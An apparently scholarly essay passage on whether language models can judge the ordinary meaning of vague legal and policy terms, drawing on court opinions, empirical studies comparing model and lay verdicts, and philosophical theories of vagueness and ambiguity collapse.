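The developer chooses the target, so the method doesn't specifically recover the base model's answers, and it adds human data only if the target comes from a survey or similar source. It also reduces the approval that preference tuning is meant to increase. With a 60/40 vote, the rewards for yes and no differ by about 0.41, so moving the ambulance verdict from 98.9% yes to 60% lowers the average reward by about 0.16. For the family car, where 99% of people say yes, matching the vote would lower it by only about 0.05, because the model would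 rarely give the unpopular answer.

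## Applying a stated rule to a contested case

Whether a park's rule against vehicles applies to an ambulance depends on what "vehicle" means, what the rule is for, what would follow from each reading, and who has the authority to decide. Someone can think that an ambulance is obviously a vehicle and still think the rule doesn't apply to it, because the rule was meant for ordinary traffic. A park warden who agrees may still have to turn the ambulance away if a court has already read the rule strictly.

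An American robbery case from 2024 involved all of these considerations. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence when a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the defendant had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. In her opinion in *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) argued that the phrase doesn't cover this. She took dictionary definitions to suggest that a physical restraint must act on the body, and argued that the word "physically" would otherwise add nothing. The guideline's commentary gives being tied, bound or locked up as examples. She also cited another court's concern that if pointing a gun counts, virtually every robbery would bring the longer sentence.

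Yet she agreed to uphold the longer sentence because binding earlier decisions of her own court had read the phrase broadly. By her count, at least five other appeals courts required more than a pointed gun, four did not, and one weighed five factors. A survey of ordinary speakers could be evidence of what the text means, but not of what an earlier decision requires.

### The trampoline case

A few months earlier Judge Kevin Newsom, a colleague of Rosenbaum's, had suggested that chatbots might help with the argument about the text. The Eleventh Circuit heard an appeal in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) from a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After a child's injury led to a lawsuit, the contractor claimed on an insurance policy that covered his "landscaping".

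Newsom found no criterion for landscaping in the dictionaries. Requiring it to be natural would exclude paths and accent lights, and requiring it to be decorative would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't say why. So he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which defined landscaping as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it answered yes. Google's Bard answered yes on a broad definition and no on one limited to plants, and described the question as a matter of opinion. Bard's answer described what Verheyen and colleagues call criterial vagueness.

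The court never had to rule on the meaning of "landscaping," because the contractor had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. There is therefore no ruling to compare with the chatbots' answers.

Newsom's main reason for consulting language models was that ordinary meaning depends on how people talk, and the models are trained on hundreds of billions of words by all kinds of people, from novelists to online commenters. He added that models take context into account and cost far less than a survey, and that a judge can publish every question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they preferred one dictionary to another. He acknowledged that models produce false statements, that they may underrepresent people who write little online, and that lawyers could try prompts until they got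 the answer they wanted. He proposed chatbots only as one aid among several.

His main reason concerns pretraining, but the systems he consulted had also been tuned. ChatGPT's "yes" and Bard's "matter of opinion" may reflect each company's tuning as much as the text that ordinary people wrote.

For a second opinion in *Deleon*, published alongside Rosenbaum's, Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". The 30 answers differed in length and phrasing, but all of them centred on bodily contact or a physical object. The variation worried him at first, but he came to see it as a virtue because people asked on the street would also give slightly different definitions with a common core.

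However, ten answers from one model can't stand in for the answers of ten speakers, and answers can differ in wording without differing in verdict. Newsom deliberately asked for a definition rather than a ruling on the facts, because he thought models, like dictionaries, were better suited to the general question. His experiment therefore can't show how often the chatbots would have counted a pointed gun as physical restraint. Repeatedly sampling a yes-or-no answer, a method he had mentioned in *Snell*, could show this. *Extraordinary Meaning (2025)*, a law review note on the two opinions, argues that practical problems make widespread use of the models undesirable for now, but predicts that the practice will spread.

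### Testing the models against lay readers

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models give stable answers and whether those answers agree with ordinary people's judgements. It used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. Waldon and colleagues had already collected about 30 verdicts on each scenario, from a total of more than 1,300 American native speakers of English. In one scenario, a policy covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS system. People could answer that the policy covered the loss, that it didn't, or that they couldn't decide. The prompt asked the models to consider just how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory".

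Seven of the 15 models were base models: Llama 3 in four sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 7B and the much older GPT-2. The other eight were tuned versions of all of these except GPT-2, plus Ministral 8B and GPT-4. The tuned 70B Llama came from a slightly later release than the base model, so that pair is not an exact match.

The researchers gave each model every scenario in nine wordings and recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. The basic wording asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no". Other wordings reversed the order of the answers, asked whether the person was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered lettered options.

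With the basic wording, three base models and three tuned models each gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 scenarios. A majority of people said "covered" on 84 scenarios and "not covered" on 54.

Models gave the same verdict on all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 model-scenario pairs. Coin tosses would produce about eight. But the models weren't simply answering at random. A model that always says "yes" would be counted as answering "covered" on four of the seven yes-or-no wordings and "not covered" on the other three. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from a preference for one answer word and from trouble with negation, both of which can occur even in a model with a stable view of what an accessory is.

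Four wordings, three of them involving disagreement or negation, produced 67% of the verdicts that went against a model's own majority. Even without those four, models were unanimous in only 33% of cases. Purushothama and colleagues note that people might also have trouble with "do you disagree that he is not covered?", and the study does not report how consistently people answer across the wordings.

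Larger and tuned models were often more consistent across wordings. GPT-4 gave the same verdict on at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 scenarios, the tuned 70B Llama for 80, and the base 70B Llama for 37. Answering by coin toss would produce that consistency for about 25. But changing "do you agree that he is covered?" to "do you agree that he is not covered?" still caused a 44-percentage-point change in the share of scenarios that the base 70B Llama classed as covered, and a 46-point change for the tuned one.

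To compare the models with people, the researchers subtracted each model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered", then fitted a straight line relating this difference to the share of people who said "covered". The fit, R², is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the line accounts for. The table shows each model's best result across the nine wordings. The last two columns, calculated here from the published slopes and fits, show how much the model's implied share of "covered" varies across scenarios, relative to how much people's share does. A value of 1 means the two vary equally.

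| Model | Best R², base | Best R², tuned | Relative variation, base | Relative variation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

GPT-4 had the best fit, 0.60, and a relative variation of 1.5. Its verdicts were more extreme than the human vote, as we would expect from sharpening, while the base models' verdicts barely changed between scenarios. The base models' relative variation is somewhat understated because they put some of their probability on tokens that are not answers. If that share were half, as in the study by Sorensen and colleagues, renormalising would roughly double their relative variation, to about 0.2.

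GPT-4's score predicted the majority verdict in 83% of scenarios when the researchers used the cut-off that best fit the human answers. Always guessing "covered" would be right in 61%. Some of GPT-4's errors were large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4's probability for "covered" was 0.85 higher than for "not covered". The prompt drew attention to "internal source", so GPT-4 may have failed to account for the fact that paint isn't water.

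### What the result says about pretraining

Purushothama and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining is not enough to prepare a model for this task. The base models' results support this conclusion, since the best had an R² of only 0.25 even with the most favourable of nine wordings. Instruction tuning improved the fit in most of the pairs, which is evidence against the idea that the raw text contains the answer and tuning only distorts it.

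The experiment is less informative about what base models have learned. Its prompts described a scenario, asked a question and ended with "Final answer is:", without any worked examples. Base models do much better on some tasks when the prompt includes a few example answers, so the flat probabilities could be a result of the prompt format rather than a lack of knowledge. Purushothama and colleagues report that Waldon's team found a related effect on the same scenarios with InstructGPT, an early tuned model. It predicted more consensus than people showed, and adding examples to the prompt reduced the problem. The reason GPT-4 did best is also unclear from the study, since it is both larger and more heavily tuned than the other models.

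Using a word is also different from judging whether it applies to a case. Gardeners often write "landscaping" but rarely discuss whether a trampoline qualifies. Purushothama and colleagues think that models asked about meaning probably draw more on what people write *about* words, in dictionaries and language forums, than on how people use them. If so, training on more everyday text might improve a model's writing without improving its judgments about whether a word applies.

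A base model's probability of 0.40 for "covered" can't be read as the share of ordinary speakers who would say "covered". On these prompts, a base model would have given a probability close to 0.40 to many scenarios on which people largely agreed. A fairer test would include people's votes on a few other scenarios in the prompt.

Later work suggests that more heavily trained models become less sensitive to wording before they come to agree with people. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues collected new human judgements on similar material and found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes of wording when it reasoned first, but that its answers still did not correlate well with people's judgements.

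### Measuring how far readers diverge

These studies test whether a model matches readers' judgments on a given case. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the ambiguity of a whole rule, as the disagreement among a chosen set of readers about how it applies to a chosen set of cases.

Each reader answers two questions about each case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the reader's judgement is

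*x* = ½[permits + (1 − prohibits)],

which is 1 if the rule only permits the case, 0 if it only prohibits it, and ½ if it does neither or both. If *m* is the average judgement across readers, the disagreement on that case is

*d* = 4*m*(1 − *m*) = average of 4*x*(1 − *x*) + 4 Var(*x*).

The rule's score is the average of *d* over all the cases. The first term on the right measures indecision within readers, and the second measures differences between them. Apart from a factor of two, the arithmetic is the same as for the repeated tests of category judgement, but here the measure of indecision comes from a pair of answers given together.

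Suppose that 50 of 100 readers say the park rule prohibits the ambulance, 30 say it permits it, and 20 say it does neither. Then *m* is 0.40 and *d* is 0.96, of which 0.20 comes from indecision and 0.76 from differences between readers. If all 100 said the rule did neither, *d* would be at its maximum of 1, even though they all agreed. Studies should therefore report the two terms separately wherever it matters whether the rule is silent or readers disagree about what it says.

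Because human readers are expensive, Dong and colleagues also built a version that runs on tuned models. GPT-5 invents cases that comply with one rule but violate another, and describes pairs of opposed stakeholders, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A model expands each description into a paragraph about that person's values, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers the two questions as that person. Without these paragraphs, the simulated readers' answers were too similar to one another, much as in other studies of simulated people.

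The test against real people used 20 university speech policies written by the researchers and 20 real campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, but with only 20 policies, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.76. The correlation also compares scores for whole policies, so it can't show whether the simulated readers disagreed on the same cases as the real ones.

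Simulated readers still predicted human disagreement better than the alternatives. A score based on how concrete the policy's words were had almost no relation to that disagreement, and asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly worked only slightly better. Asking it to imagine how far people would disagree also worked poorly. Ni and colleagues, by contrast, found an advantage for stated estimates, perhaps because their models estimated a percentage for one item at a time. Here the model gave a whole policy a single rating from 1 to 7 without seeing any cases. Asking for a percentage on each case would test whether simulated readers are necessary.

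### One specification, several verdicts

Developers also write rules for AI systems, in documents called constitutions or specifications, and much of the wording is as open to interpretation as "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives "biased" and "legitimate" as examples. A model that follows such a document has to interpret these words, and no appeals court reviews its interpretation.

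Two recent studies, both of which Dong and colleagues summarise, measured how much the application of principles depends on who applies them. Clifford and colleagues (2026) reconstructed written principles from data about which responses people preferred, then had different "executors" apply them. Executors applying the same principles agreed only 73% of the time. If each judgement was a choice between two responses, as is usual with preference data, random choices would have produced 50% agreement, and an 84 to 16 split on every item would have produced 73%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that it only makes sense to evaluate principles together with whoever interprets them. Without repeating the test, we can't tell whether the executors consistently interpreted the principles differently or wavered on close calls.

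He and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of verdicts from a panel of language models that judged whether behaviour complied with a rule. A panel of ten that split seven to three would score 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1. They adapted two remedies from law. One revises the rule repeatedly, as an agency does when it writes regulations, and the other tells the models how to interpret the rule, like the canons that courts use. Either could make the panel's verdicts more uniform, but models that agree with each other may still disagree with the public or with the people who wrote the rule.

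### Mirroring the split, deciding, or flagging the case

Suppose a system applying the park rule estimates, correctly, that 60% of people think the rule covers the ambulance. It could reproduce that split in its answers, choose one verdict, or report that the case is contested.

Mirroring makes the most sense when the legal test is what ordinary people would understand. Chief Justice John Roberts, in an oral argument quoted by Purushothama and colleagues, suggested that the most useful way to settle such questions would be to poll a hundred ordinary speakers. If those speakers would split 60/40, a model that accurately reported the split would supply the result of the poll. It is much harder to defend a system that draws its verdicts at random in those proportions, because it would treat two identical ambulances differently 48% of the time. A judge given the percentages would still have to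 decide whether 60% is enough to make a meaning the ordinary one.

People can at least plan around a system that always gives the same verdict, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models must often pick one reading to be useful. People who would trust a model to decide can cite a study by Martínez, which Purushothama and colleagues describe. On questions from decided American cases, GPT-4 gave the lay majority's answer 78% of the time, and 83% where that majority was clear. Martínez concluded that models can agree with the lay consensus at least as often as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their own figures are similar to Martínez's but draw the opposite conclusion, because the model is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when.

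Even if a model were accurate, that wouldn't settle who should decide. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that help judges to interpret the law as high-risk, and Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, quotes a recital stating that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". One harm in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' taxonomy is that a model's verdict moves the power to fix a term's meaning from publicly accountable people to the companies that design and deploy the model. Corbo adds that even a system more accurate than its rivals can make decisions worse overall if every court adopts it, because they would all then make the same mistakes. In *Deleon*, Rosenbaum cited the division between appeals courts as a reason for her own court to reconsider its reading. If all of those courts had followed one model, she would have had no division to cite, which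 suggests how shared mistakes could persist.

Flagging leaves the decision with a person who has the authority to make it, but it takes that person's time. It helps only if the system flags the right cases. Radharapu and colleagues found that tuned models readily call a question debatable when a prompt offers that option, so a flag should depend on an estimate of how the vote would split. Ni and colleagues obtained estimates that were off by about 0.2 or more on contested items. With errors of that size, a system told to flag any case with a minority above 25% could mistake a 60/40 split for 80/20 and fail to flag it.

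Drafters could also use Dong and colleagues' measure to find contested cases before a rule takes effect, then reword the rule until readers agree. Sometimes drafters leave a rule vague on purpose, so that it can fit new circumstances or so that people who disagree about details can support the same text. Dong and colleagues found little evidence that ambiguity broadens support in this way. In four online consultations in Taiwan and Austria, statements with higher ambiguity scores did not reliably attract more support from both opposing groups. In a British experiment, participants were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements, and opponents were hardly any more likely to agree with them. The ambiguity scores in both the consultations and the experiment came from simulated readers, which the researchers had checked against human readers only on the topic of university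 speech.

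## Whether lost disagreement is lost information about vagueness

A 60/40 split over the ambulance may show that "vehicle" is vague in that case, but this depends on what vagueness is, and philosophers disagree about that. Their theories also differ on whether a model that confidently answers "yes" has made a mistake, made a choice open to any speaker, or left out something its listeners needed.

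### What a divided vote shows on each theory

Most of these theories are partly attempts to solve the *sorites paradox*, which Eubulides of Miletus formulated in the fourth century BC. A hundred thousand grains of wheat make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. If we repeat that step often enough, we must conclude that a single grain is a heap. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain what is wrong with the step, and the explanation usually implies an account of borderline cases.

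*Epistemicists* believe that the step fails at one exact number of grains, but that nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson (1996) defends this view in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, holding that what we say with vague words is true or false, though in borderline cases we can't know which. Crispin Wright (1995), a critic of the view, notes in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* that epistemicists have to put it all down to ignorance of where the line is when people hesitate, disagree irresolvably, or agree that any clear verdict would be improper.

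On this theory, either the 60 people or the 40 are right about the ambulance, and we can't tell which from the vote. A model that answers "yes" with certainty could be right, but its certainty would still be a mistake because nobody has evidence that could justify it. The vote also gives no special reason for a confidence of exactly 60%.

*Supervaluationists*, among them Kit Fine in a 1975 paper, hold that a vague word can be made precise in many admissible ways, called sharpenings, each with an exact cut-off. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. *The Psychology of Vagueness* (Alxatib and Pelletier, 2011) gives an example with three sharpenings of "tall", at 177, 180 and 182 centimetres. "He is tall" is true of a man of 185 centimetres and false of a man of 170. It is neither true nor false of a man of 179, because he is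 above only the 177 cut-off.

If both sides of the ambulance vote are using admissible sharpenings, a flat "yes" or a flat "no" is an error, because either answer presents as true something that holds on only some of them. But in this basic form of the theory, a statement's status depends only on whether it holds on all, some or none of the sharpenings, so a 60/40 case and a 90/10 case could have the same status. *Subvaluationists* use the same sharpenings but count a statement as true if it holds on at least one. For them, "yes" and "no" are both true of the ambulance, and a model that gives only one of them is right but incomplete.

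On *degree theories*, a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. "An ambulance is a vehicle" might be true to degree 0.6, and a confident "yes" rounds this up to 1. The degree can differ from the share of people who say yes, because everyone could agree that the statement is 0.6 true.

The mathematician Émile Borel proposed using probability instead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* entry, he thought the question of whether some grains form a heap was "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer". *Vague judgment* (2017) develops his remarks into a model in which people perceive a magnitude such as height imprecisely and compare it with their own criterion. The share of yes answers then rises smoothly with height, even if no statement is ever partly true.

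Wright's own view lies between those of the epistemicists and the theorists who see a gap in the language. In *On Being in a Quandary* (2001) he describes indeterminacy as a kind of intellectual bafflement, which he calls *quandary*. In *Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox* (2019) he declines to assert that every borderline statement is true or false, but he doesn't conclude that the rules of language have run out. Greenough's *On what it is to be in a quandary* (2009) attributes to him the claim that a verdict on a borderline case may, for all anyone knows, amount to knowledge. It follows that no one is entitled to call either the model's "yes" or an opposing "no" an error. Wright concedes some objections and revises his argument in *Rosenkranz on Quandary, Vagueness and Intuitionism* (2003), and Greenough recommends a version of the view that drops the claim about knowledge.

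Stewart Shapiro and Diana Raffman hold that the language itself allows the disagreement. For Shapiro, a competent speaker may go either way on a borderline case, although verdicts already accepted in a conversation can constrain later ones. Raffman distinguishes cases where speakers must apply a word from cases where they merely may. On both views, a confident "yes" about the ambulance is permissible, and the model would be wrong only if it added that people who say "no" are misusing the word. But the split in people's answers also matters more on these views than on any other, because it is direct evidence of how much freedom speakers have. That evidence is missing from the output of a model that always says "yes", even if each answer is permissible.

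*Vagueness Without Ignorance* extends this freedom to saying neither yes nor no. Suppose you can see that a glass is between 60% and 70% full, and someone who can't see it asks whether it is "pretty full". You may hesitate because either answer could mislead them, not because you lack a fact about the glass or about English. Saying "about two thirds full" would tell them more than a yes or a no.

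### Disagreement without vagueness, and the reverse

People can disagree when nothing is vague. If we asked a hundred people whether a sealed jar holds an even number of marbles, half might say yes and half no, although "even" has no borderline cases among whole numbers. People can also disagree because they have something to gain, as the contractor and the insurer did in the trampoline case. Mickus and colleagues name bias and differences in expertise and culture as other causes of disagreement among annotators.

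Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999), in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, tested whether people treat vague words as if they had sharp boundaries in unknown places. They gave questionnaires about words such as "tall", "old" and "long" to 652 Italian students. Some students wrote down the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is tall, and others the greatest height that makes it false. Nobody judged a particular man, so the results don't include judgments of any borderline case. In one of the studies, the averages were 179.6 and 164.1 centimetres, with a gap of about 15 centimetres between them where neither verdict applied. For "old" the gap was 14 years.

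The researchers then asked about sharp but unfamiliar boundaries, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italian men, and again found gaps. They concluded that people represent vague words as having sharp boundaries and avoid the region where the boundary might be, because they would rather withhold a word than apply it wrongly.

Students' answers about the sharp boundary also varied widely. Estimates of the greatest height below the average had a standard deviation of 33 centimetres, compared with 15 for the greatest height that isn't tall. Only 43 students answered the question about the average, and a few strange answers could account for much of the difference. The wording may also have encouraged a loose reading of "average". Still, people can plainly give very different answers to a question that contains no vague word.

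The gaps are poor evidence for epistemicism. Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011), in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, noticed that the questionnaire asked for the smallest height but then had students fill in a number such that any man of at least that height is truly "tall". Any safely large number meets that condition. They repeated the study in English with the original wording and found gaps for all three words. With a clearer question, the gaps for "old" and "long" disappeared, and the one for "tall" reversed. They also objected that the question assumes an exact boundary, which is part of what epistemicists need to prove. They concluded that experiments of this kind can't support any theory of vagueness.

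A case can also be indeterminate without causing disagreement. Wright's *Vagueness, response dependence and rule following* (2005) gives an example with the invented word "dommal". All dogs are dommals, only mammals can be dommals, and there are no other rules. Everyone who understands the word and is asked whether a cat is a dommal will reply that they have no basis for a verdict, so there would be no disagreement for a model to reproduce.

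Wright uses the example as a contrast with ordinary vague words. He says competent people give conflicting verdicts on a borderline case of baldness, and one person may give different verdicts at different times, rather than everyone recognising that no verdict is available. If he is right, a divided vote is a typical symptom of vagueness, though it has other causes too. A yes-or-no survey can't test his claim, because it gives people no way to report that a case is borderline.

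### Experiments that offered more than yes or no

Alxatib and Pelletier showed 76 Canadian undergraduates a picture of five men in a police line-up, who appeared to be between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet 6 inches tall. For each man, the students marked four statements as true, false or "can't tell", in an order that varied from sheet to sheet. Nearly everyone agreed that the tallest man was tall and the shortest was not. The 5-foot-11 man was the borderline case, and the table gives the answers about him.

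| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The first row shows the students divided almost evenly over whether the man was tall, but their other answers show much more agreement. Students accepted the last two statements, which sound contradictory, most often for this man. The published overlaps imply that 53 of the 76 students (70%) accepted at least one of the two, so most of the group recognised him as an in-between case.

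Of the 41 students who called him neither tall nor not tall, 21 also marked one of the two simple statements true and the other false. So people can give a definite verdict on a case without considering it clear.

Alxatib and Pelletier take these answers as evidence against epistemicism. If the man is either tall or not tall and people merely don't know which, more of them should have chosen "can't tell", and hardly anyone should have accepted "tall and not tall". Alxatib and Pelletier propose that people read "tall" strictly when it stands alone, as tall on every sharpening, and loosely when the strict reading would make a sentence absurd. But the students may have meant something like "tall for a jockey but not for a basketball player", which an epistemicist can accept. So the experiment is better evidence about how people describe borderline cases than about which theory is correct.

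The table also undermines the idea that a statement's degree of truth is the share of people who accept it. In standard fuzzy logic, a common form of degree theory, "A and B" is only as true as the less true of A and B. Since 25% of students accepted "not tall", "tall and not tall" could score no more than 25%, but 45% accepted it.

Serchuk and colleagues offered more answers. They asked 350 students at the University of Calgary to imagine a woman somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich, or between clearly heavy and clearly not heavy. Each student then chose one of six descriptions of the statement that she is rich, or that she is heavy. The percentages below combine the two groups.

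| Description of the statement | Share of students |
|---|---|
| True | 8% |
| False | 20% |
| Not true, but also not false | 30% |
| Partially true and partially false | 22% |
| Both true and false | 9% |
| True or false, but I don't know which | 12% |

Only 28% of the students gave a plain verdict, and only 12% chose the answer closest to epistemicism. The researchers had told them that the woman was in between, so they didn't have to recognise this themselves. But people who agree that a case is in between can evidently still disagree about how to describe it. The students agreed much more about the statement that she was *definitely* rich or heavy, which 73% called false.

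Some of the division in a yes-or-no vote comes from the question's format, because people who would otherwise say "not really either" have to pick a side. A model that reproduces a 60/40 vote has matched people's answers to a yes-or-no question, which may differ from what they would say if they could describe the case freely.

### What a confident answer leaves out

Even when people have to answer yes or no, their votes contain information that a sharpened model's answers can lose. Suppose 95% of people say a moped is a vehicle under the park rule, 60% say an ambulance is, and a model answers "yes" to both every time. The model's answers don't show that people disagree more about the ambulance than about the moped.

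We can measure the lost information. Suppose someone sees only a model's answers about one of the two vehicles, picked at random, and has to guess which vehicle it is. With the confident model, she will be right half the time, however many answers she sees. If the model's answers follow the human vote instead, and she sees one answer and guesses "ambulance" after a no and "moped" after a yes, she will be right 67.5% of the time. If she sees ten answers and guesses "ambulance" when at least two are no, she will be right about 93% of the time. Telling two equally likely items apart takes one *bit* of information. A single answer from a model that follows the human vote supplies about 0.14 of a bit, and the confident model's answers supply none.

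This argument applies to the model's answers, but not necessarily to the model itself. If tuning only made the verdicts more confident, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.999 for the moped and 0.98 for the ambulance. A researcher who can read those probabilities can still tell the two cases apart, but a person using a chatbot sees two identical answers. Also, the missing information is about how people vote, which is only indirect evidence of vagueness.

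An obvious reply is that one speaker doesn't have to imitate a population. If you ask a friend whether the ambulance counts as a vehicle, she will probably say yes or no, and you won't fault her for not representing the people who disagree. She can also call it a borderline case, and do so every time you ask. One such answer is a more reliable sign that the case is borderline than ten sampled verdicts. A model that always calls the ambulance borderline and the moped a vehicle never varies its answers, but they still distinguish the borderline case from the clear one.

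This reply is convincing for a single conversation, as long as the model uses the label selectively. A model that also labeled the moped borderline would be as uninformative as one that always answered yes.

The label "borderline" is also coarse. There seems to be no sharp line between clear cases and borderline ones, which philosophers call *higher-order vagueness*. Someone has to decide whether an item that splits people 80/20 is borderline, and if it is, the label doesn't distinguish it from a 60/40 item. A stated percentage could, but tuned models' estimates are often too rough.

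The comparison with a friend also fails when much of a population relies on one model. Your friend's "yes" doesn't change other people's verdicts, so the community still disagrees. If everyone consults the same model and repeats its answer, that disagreement may disappear. Hampton connects graded membership with conceptual boundaries that people create and maintain through their use of language. If he is right, millions of identical verdicts could in time change how people use "vehicle", and the ambulance might stop being a borderline case. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason to judge a widely used model by the combined effect of its answers. Answering "this is borderline" would shift the boundary less than a flat verdict would, and the model could give that answer every time instead of varying its verdicts at random.

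### Which risks of ambiguity collapse depend on spread

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model settles on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways in which people normally argue about meaning. They include vague terms as well as ambiguous ones. People settle meanings all the time, but the researchers give three reasons for treating models differently. First, models are cheap and always available, so any tendency they have operates on a huge scale. Second, users often take their polished answers as final. Third, their interpretations usually lack the traceable reasoning and the right of appeal that a court's interpretations have.

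The taxonomy has nine risks. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't separate the effects of lost spread from those of unhedged wording, but imagining two systems can help us do so. One gives a flat "yes" to 60% of the people who ask about the ambulance and a flat "no" to the rest. The other tells everyone that the ambulance is borderline and gives the reasons on each side. The table gives a judgement of how each system would affect each risk, compared with a model that always answers "yes".

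| Risk | What goes wrong | Flat answers, split 60/40 | Always "borderline", with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative closure | People stop weighing interpretations themselves | No help | Helps |
| Pedagogical erosion | Learners get less practice at interpreting | No help | Helps a little |
| Displacement of interpretive authority | Model makers settle meanings instead of accountable people | No help | Helps if a person then decides |
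| Epistemic narrowing | Other interpretations, or the grey zone itself, drop out of sight | No help to someone who asks once | Helps |
| Normative smuggling | A value judgement passes for a neutral fact | No help | Helps |
| Interpretive lock-in | An early interpretation becomes the default | Helps | Helps if later users keep the hedge |
| Monoculture | All models resolve a term in the same way | Helps | Helps |
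| Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups unknowingly use a term differently, or lose a useful vagueness | Can make it worse | Helps |
| Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People lose the habit of leaving questions open | No help | Helps |

On this account, most of the risks come from the wording. The risk that most directly concerns vagueness is what the researchers call *loss of residuals*, a form of epistemic narrowing in which a model forces a borderline case into a definite category. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library for books that depict "sex acts", which a state law had prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues consider the Bible a classic borderline case. A librarian who asks about it once needs a short explanation of why the case is hard, and gains nothing from a model that would have answered differently on another day.

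The spread of a model's answers matters more when many of them are collected in one dataset. Social scientists use models to label posts as toxic, and later researchers may treat those labels as the truth. If the model always resolves a certain kind of borderline post the same way, the dataset will show no disagreement about those posts. A hedged explanation won't prevent this if the dataset records only labels. Varied labels would preserve some of the disagreement across similar posts, though recording a percentage for each post would do so more accurately.

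Miscommunication, one form of the breakdown of shared meaning, gets worse when a model's answers vary more. If a model gives two colleagues different unqualified definitions of "equality", they may misunderstand each other without noticing. Consistent answers would at least avoid this problem.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues see more value in disagreement between models than He and colleagues, who tried to reduce it. A panel of models applying one of Anthropic's principles, about humanity's benefit, disagreed on 85% of the scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this as a sign that reasonable people would disagree too, and they argue that unanimity might be more troubling because it would create a false consensus. But models, like annotators, can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with whether reasonable people would. To support the inference, we would need evidence that the models disagree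 on the same scenarios as people do.

The taxonomy is conceptual. It organises examples, some of which are only warnings in the press, and its creators hope others will measure the harms.

One proposed remedy does depend on variation in a model's verdicts. Dave Wilner outlines a content-moderation system in which a model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the system flags the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. Sharpening could disable this check, because a model that is certain about a 60/40 case may give the same verdict under every paraphrase.

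The check also assumes that models are inconsistent where people disagree. Mickus and colleagues tested a related assumption on ChaosNLI by comparing how divided each of two groups of classifiers was over an item with how divided the human annotators were. The rank correlations for the two groups were 0.28 and 0.22 on the SNLI items, and 0.00 and 0.16 on the MNLI items. This test measured disagreement between classifiers, whereas Wilner's system relies on a single model's inconsistency. But Purushothama and colleagues found that single models often reversed their verdicts when a question contained a negation, and such reversals are also a poor guide to whether a case is borderline. A system that relied on this inconsistency could send the policy writers many clear cases and miss some that divide people.
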